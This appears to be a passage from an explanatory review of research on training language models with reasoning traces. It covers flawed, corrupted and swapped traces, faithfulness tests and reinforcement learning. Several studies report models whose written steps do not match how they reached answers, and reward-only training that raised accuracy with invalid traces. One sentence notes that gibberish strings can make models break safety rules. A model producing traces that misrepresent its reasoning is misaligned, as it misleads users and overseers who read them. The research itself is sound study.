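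Comparing right and wrong traces from the same teacher shows what correctness contributes. All three students did better on programming when trained on right traces, and far better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, students reached 34–38% with right traces and 16–21% with wrong ones. A Countdown expression either reaches the target or doesn't, and the untrained students solved no puzzles without examples, so they had little skill to rely on.

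A trace's final answer also doesn't reliably show whether its reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the Gemma teacher's traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four of the right-answer traces were unsound. In one of those four, the teacher counted the same course selections several times and still arrived at the correct total of 9. Experiments that sort traces by final answer therefore compare two groups that each contain both good and bad reasoning.

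### How wrong can the steps be?

Chandra and colleagues then asked the teacher for thoroughly wrong solutions. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons need. The correct answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26. The researchers mixed increasing proportions of these flawed traces with traces that reached the right answer, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

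| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

When a quarter of the traces were flawed, the student kept only 55% of the gain over the 12% it had scored before training. Chandra and colleagues call this proportion tolerable because the student still did about as well as with human solutions. With three quarters flawed, the gain was gone, and with only flawed traces the student did worse than before training. These are the best scores from each training run on a test of 500 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the downward trend is much larger than that.

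The lemonade solution stays on topic, and each step uses the result of the one before. It also resembles the teacher's other work, since at the start of training the student model predicted the flawed traces about as well as the correct ones. Wang and colleagues' unsound demonstrations were relevant and coherent too, and prompts that used them kept most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. But fine-tuning on the coherent, flawed traces produced no gain. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ and the lemonade traces always end in wrong answers. Still, the difference is what we should expect if fine-tuning makes a model less able to ignore its examples.

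Small amounts of corruption are much less harmful. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers damaged 5% to 20% of the reasoning steps in Qwen3-4B's training data by deleting parts of them or replacing parts with random symbols. The model's accuracy did not fall significantly.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, corrupted up to 100% of the training examples. They inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried each error through all the later steps. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct training data to an average of 13.8% when every example contained an error. Before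 this training, the model had solved 22% with a single attempt, so the corrupted examples made it worse.

Training on the corrupted data preserved only 32% of the accuracy here, compared with 95% for wrong answers in Li and colleagues' experiment. Student size can't fully explain the gap, because Yu and colleagues' smallest student had only 1.7 billion parameters and lost almost no accuracy. The length of the traces probably matters. A GSM8K solution has only a few steps, so an early error spoils most of it, and Misra and colleagues found that errors in the first equation hurt more than errors in the last. The worst results came from traces with correct steps and a wrong answer that did not follow from them. Such examples teach a student to answer without using its own steps, whereas a teacher model's unintended mistakes at least lead to the answer it gives.

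Misra and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for right answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% however corrupt the first set of examples had been. It reached 69.3% when the model had started with only eight three-line examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, compared with 60.7% after the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of a solution from examples and the reasoning from rewards. They tested only one small model on one set of problems, but the result fits the behavioral hypothesis, with the qualification that correctness had to come from something other than the examples.

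Correct traces also differ greatly in their value as training data. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared traces with correct answers from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the same roughly 500,000 problems. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces and 50.5% after training on the OpenAI ones. Deleting random steps from the traces badly hurt students of the OpenAI model, whose traces proceed directly towards the answer. It barely affected students of DeepSeek-R1, whose traces explore many side branches, and even improved their results on some tests. The damage that Li, Cao and colleagues measured from deletion may therefore be partly due to their choice of teacher, QwQ.

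All of these experiments score student models by their answers, but a student's answers can improve while its reasoning steps get worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a step-by-step audit of a model distilled to answer medical questions. On 784 questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps the audit could not settle.

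## Whether the results count against genuine reasoning

The case against genuine reasoning fits into three lines:

1. If traces help a model through their meaning, learning from meaningless traces should hurt it.
2. Learning from meaningless traces barely hurts it.
3. Therefore, the meaning of traces is not what helps.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar argument in a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They cite, among other evidence, Li and colleagues' experiment, which they describe as showing that a student model improved after training on traces with "largely incorrect mathematical operations".

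Their own conclusion is narrower than the third line. They accept that traces make models more accurate, and they do not object to research on how traces help the model. They object to the belief that users can read a trace to learn how the model reached its answer. In their view, a trace can have a readable meaning but doesn't need one. A trace may be readable because the training data contained similar explanations by people, and the model may have computed its answer differently. They also consider the belief dangerous. In an experiment they describe, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when it came with a trace.

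As an alternative, they suggest thinking of a trace as extra text that the model adds to its own prompt. For a task prompt T, some added text A may make a right answer more likely:

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

This inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. Strings of apparent gibberish can get a model to break its safety rules, so unreadable text can steer a model. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative.

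### Given traces and written traces

The first two lines of the argument are about the traces a model learns from, but the third also covers the traces it writes. If demonstrations mainly show a model what its output should look like, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the model can ignore their errors and write sound steps of its own. Its accuracy would then hold up even though its answers depended entirely on what those steps mean.

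Misra and colleagues connect their fine-tuning results with a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format. They also cite a limit to the hypothesis. In later work, formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data.

The second line of argument is also too general. Shuffling the steps of demonstrations, which destroys much of their meaning, hurt models' performance both in prompts and in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' study in particular is weak support for the sceptics, because the student model did far worse than before training when every digit in its traces was random.

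The sceptics' best reply is that a right answer never shows that the trace is valid, and Kambhampati and colleagues point out that evaluations of reasoning models rarely check anything but the answer. Even valid steps might only imitate human writing. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a middle position, in which the written tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, but what they do in the computation need not match what they mean in English.

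Nwadike and colleagues reply that imperfect faithfulness is a reason to measure and improve traces, not to dismiss them. They cite work arguing that many faithfulness tests are too strict because they require a trace to mention everything that influenced the answer. A hint in the question can affect the answer through the written steps even if no step mentions it.

Accuracy figures can't settle this disagreement, and traces in ordinary language are hard to check, so two groups trained models on problems where a program can check every step.

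### Mazes and arithmetic

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and used a design adapted from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They were trained on traces from A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly visits the most promising one. Each line of a trace records a cell that the algorithm listed or visited, so a program can replay the trace and detect errors such as a visit to a wall.

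The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes, so each training example had the right path for its own maze but a trace of a search through a different one. They trained some models on corridor mazes without loops and others on mazes with randomly scattered walls, and tested both on new mazes, including caves generated by a random walk. They report a model trained without traces only for the corridor mazes.

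| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Valid traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces kept 105% of the gain on corridor mazes, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. When models trained on valid traces answered correctly, their trace was also valid 97.7% of the time on corridor mazes and 81.1% of the time on mazes with scattered walls. The swapped-trace result is much stronger evidence for the sceptics than the prompt studies are, because the traces the models themselves wrote were about the wrong maze.

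Mixing valid and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than using only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. But a mixture leaves fewer examples of each kind to learn from, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

Puduppully and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in September 2026 on synthetic arithmetic problems, using models with 124 million parameters. Training covered problems of up to 15 operations. The model trained on swapped traces scored 82% at familiar difficulty, but its accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations increased. The overall score was still high because nearly half the test problems needed four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those.

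| Training traces | Up to 15 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Beyond the training range, the model trained on swapped traces scored barely above the 15% it would have scored by always answering zero. It also did worse than the model without traces at every difficulty in the table. Its traces didn't help, and it seems to have solved the short problems without using them.

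Jumbling the words and numbers in the first 10% of each trace's sentences did not lower accuracy, although the checker rejected every trace the model wrote. This is weaker evidence against the value of traces than it seems, because the checker rejects a whole trace for one unreadable passage, and the rest of each trace was well formed. The first sentence of a valid trace also only copies a number from the problem, so the model could easily do without it. Jumbling 30% of the sentences removed more of the working and lowered accuracy considerably.

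For the model trained only on valid traces, the share of right answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, 377 traces were invalid because a step used the wrong quantity. In 353 of them, the mistake didn't change the result, because the wrong quantity led to the same value or a later step multiplied the error by zero. These cases show that a reader can't infer a sound derivation from a right answer, but they don't show that the model got the answer from somewhere else, because it still followed from the numbers in the trace.

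A strict check can also fail a reasoning trace for a mistake that no later step depends on. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that most errors in the traces it examined were not used to derive the final answer.

### Why swapped traces helped in one study and failed in the other

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made their test problems unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size. The harder arithmetic problems needed a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the one before. A model can solve a short chain internally, but for a long one it has to write down usable partial results, which a trace about another problem doesn't contain.

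Swapped traces might still help with mazes by giving the model more tokens to compute over. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to write meaningless filler did well on a task whose parts can be computed in parallel. Filler did not substitute for ordinary traces when each step depended on the last.

The explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly. Valmeekam and colleagues tried mazes that required longer searches, but only with a model trained on valid traces. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% at familiar lengths to 16.2% on the longest searches, and the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. Testing a model trained on swapped traces on the same mazes would show whether its advantage also disappears on longer searches.

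### From small models to large ones

Training from scratch gives researchers full control over a model's training data, but it removes the ability that the opposing side says demonstrations elicit. A model trained only on swapped traces has had no chance to learn valid ones, whereas a large pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of sound mathematics. These experiments show that a network can give right answers after irrelevant traces, but not that large models usually do so. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results should not be extrapolated directly to the most advanced systems.

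Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on corridor mazes, with A* traces written in English. They consider the results largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on answers alone raised it to 99.7%, so the traces were unnecessary. They acknowledge that the model may already have been able to solve mazes and needed only to learn the answer format.

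The three kinds of training differed more clearly on a less familiar type of corridor maze, where the model scored 78.2% after training on answers alone, 99.3% after valid traces and 76.6% after swapped ones. Valid traces gave the best result on four of the five maze types, and swapped traces did worse than answers alone on four. When the model trained on valid traces answered correctly, its trace was always valid on the three types of corridor maze, but only 33.7% of the time in caves. For this pretrained model, the content of the traces mattered in most settings, and the large benefit of swapped traces disappeared.

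Other evidence from pretrained models favours the sceptics. Kambhampati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that a program could split into checkable parts. Models trained on incorrect traces with right answers did better than models trained on correct traces.

### What reinforcement learning does to the steps

Both studies relevant to whether reinforcement learning repairs invalid traces used rewards for right answers, regardless of the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way and measured trace validity before and after.

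| Model and its test mazes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces among right answers, before | Valid traces among right answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces, corridors | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Valid traces, scattered walls | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped traces, corridors | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped traces, scattered walls | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

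Validity stayed high for the corridor model and fell by almost half for the model trained on scattered walls. Multiplying the second model's accuracy by its validity gives the share of problems it answered correctly with a valid trace, which fell from about 46% before reinforcement learning to 39% afterwards. The share it answered correctly with an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%, so all of the extra accuracy came with invalid traces. This is possible because a right answer earns the same reward whether or not the search before it was valid.

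Reinforcement learning also restored the accuracy that Misra and colleagues' model had lost through training on corrupted solutions. But they graded only final answers, so their results don't fully support their title, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They did sort 601 traces from a preliminary run by type of error, but all of those traces ended in wrong answers. In the maze study, a model reached 99.5% accuracy without writing any valid traces, so the restored accuracy doesn't show that the model's reasoning recovered too.

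Misra and colleagues' model may well have returned to sound reasoning. It was pretrained on ordinary text, and its corrupted examples at least concerned the right problems, so it could have produced valid steps, unlike a maze model that had seen only swapped traces. Confirming this would require checking the steps behind its right answers.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Checking validity does not measure faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by inserting mistakes into a model's own trace, but a changed answer might mean only that the edit confused the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by designing each edit to imply one particular new answer.

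The researchers used problems that require a chain of two to six lookups among invented names, with all the facts in the prompt. The model writes the name it finds at each step. The researchers replaced one of these names with another, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted a success only if the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new name. With Qwen3-4B, this happened in 88.2% of 873 cases.

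In a stricter test, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane left the written name unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that point with activity from a run in which the step had named something else. The answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activity at a random position. They conclude that editing the text overstates how far the answer depends on the step, perhaps because the model detects the altered text and follows it.

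In most cases, the step affected the answer as a reader would expect from its meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the meaning of written steps plays no role. But these were small models doing artificial lookups, and only runs with originally correct answers counted. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also depended less on its steps as the chains grew, and its rate in the stricter test fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six.

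Results on more varied tasks are less favourable. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, began the traces of 12 open reasoning models with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and law. They judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies, such as correcting the mistake without identifying the flaw in the planted argument. After accounting for differences between models and tasks, they found no statistically significant link between accuracy and faithfulness.
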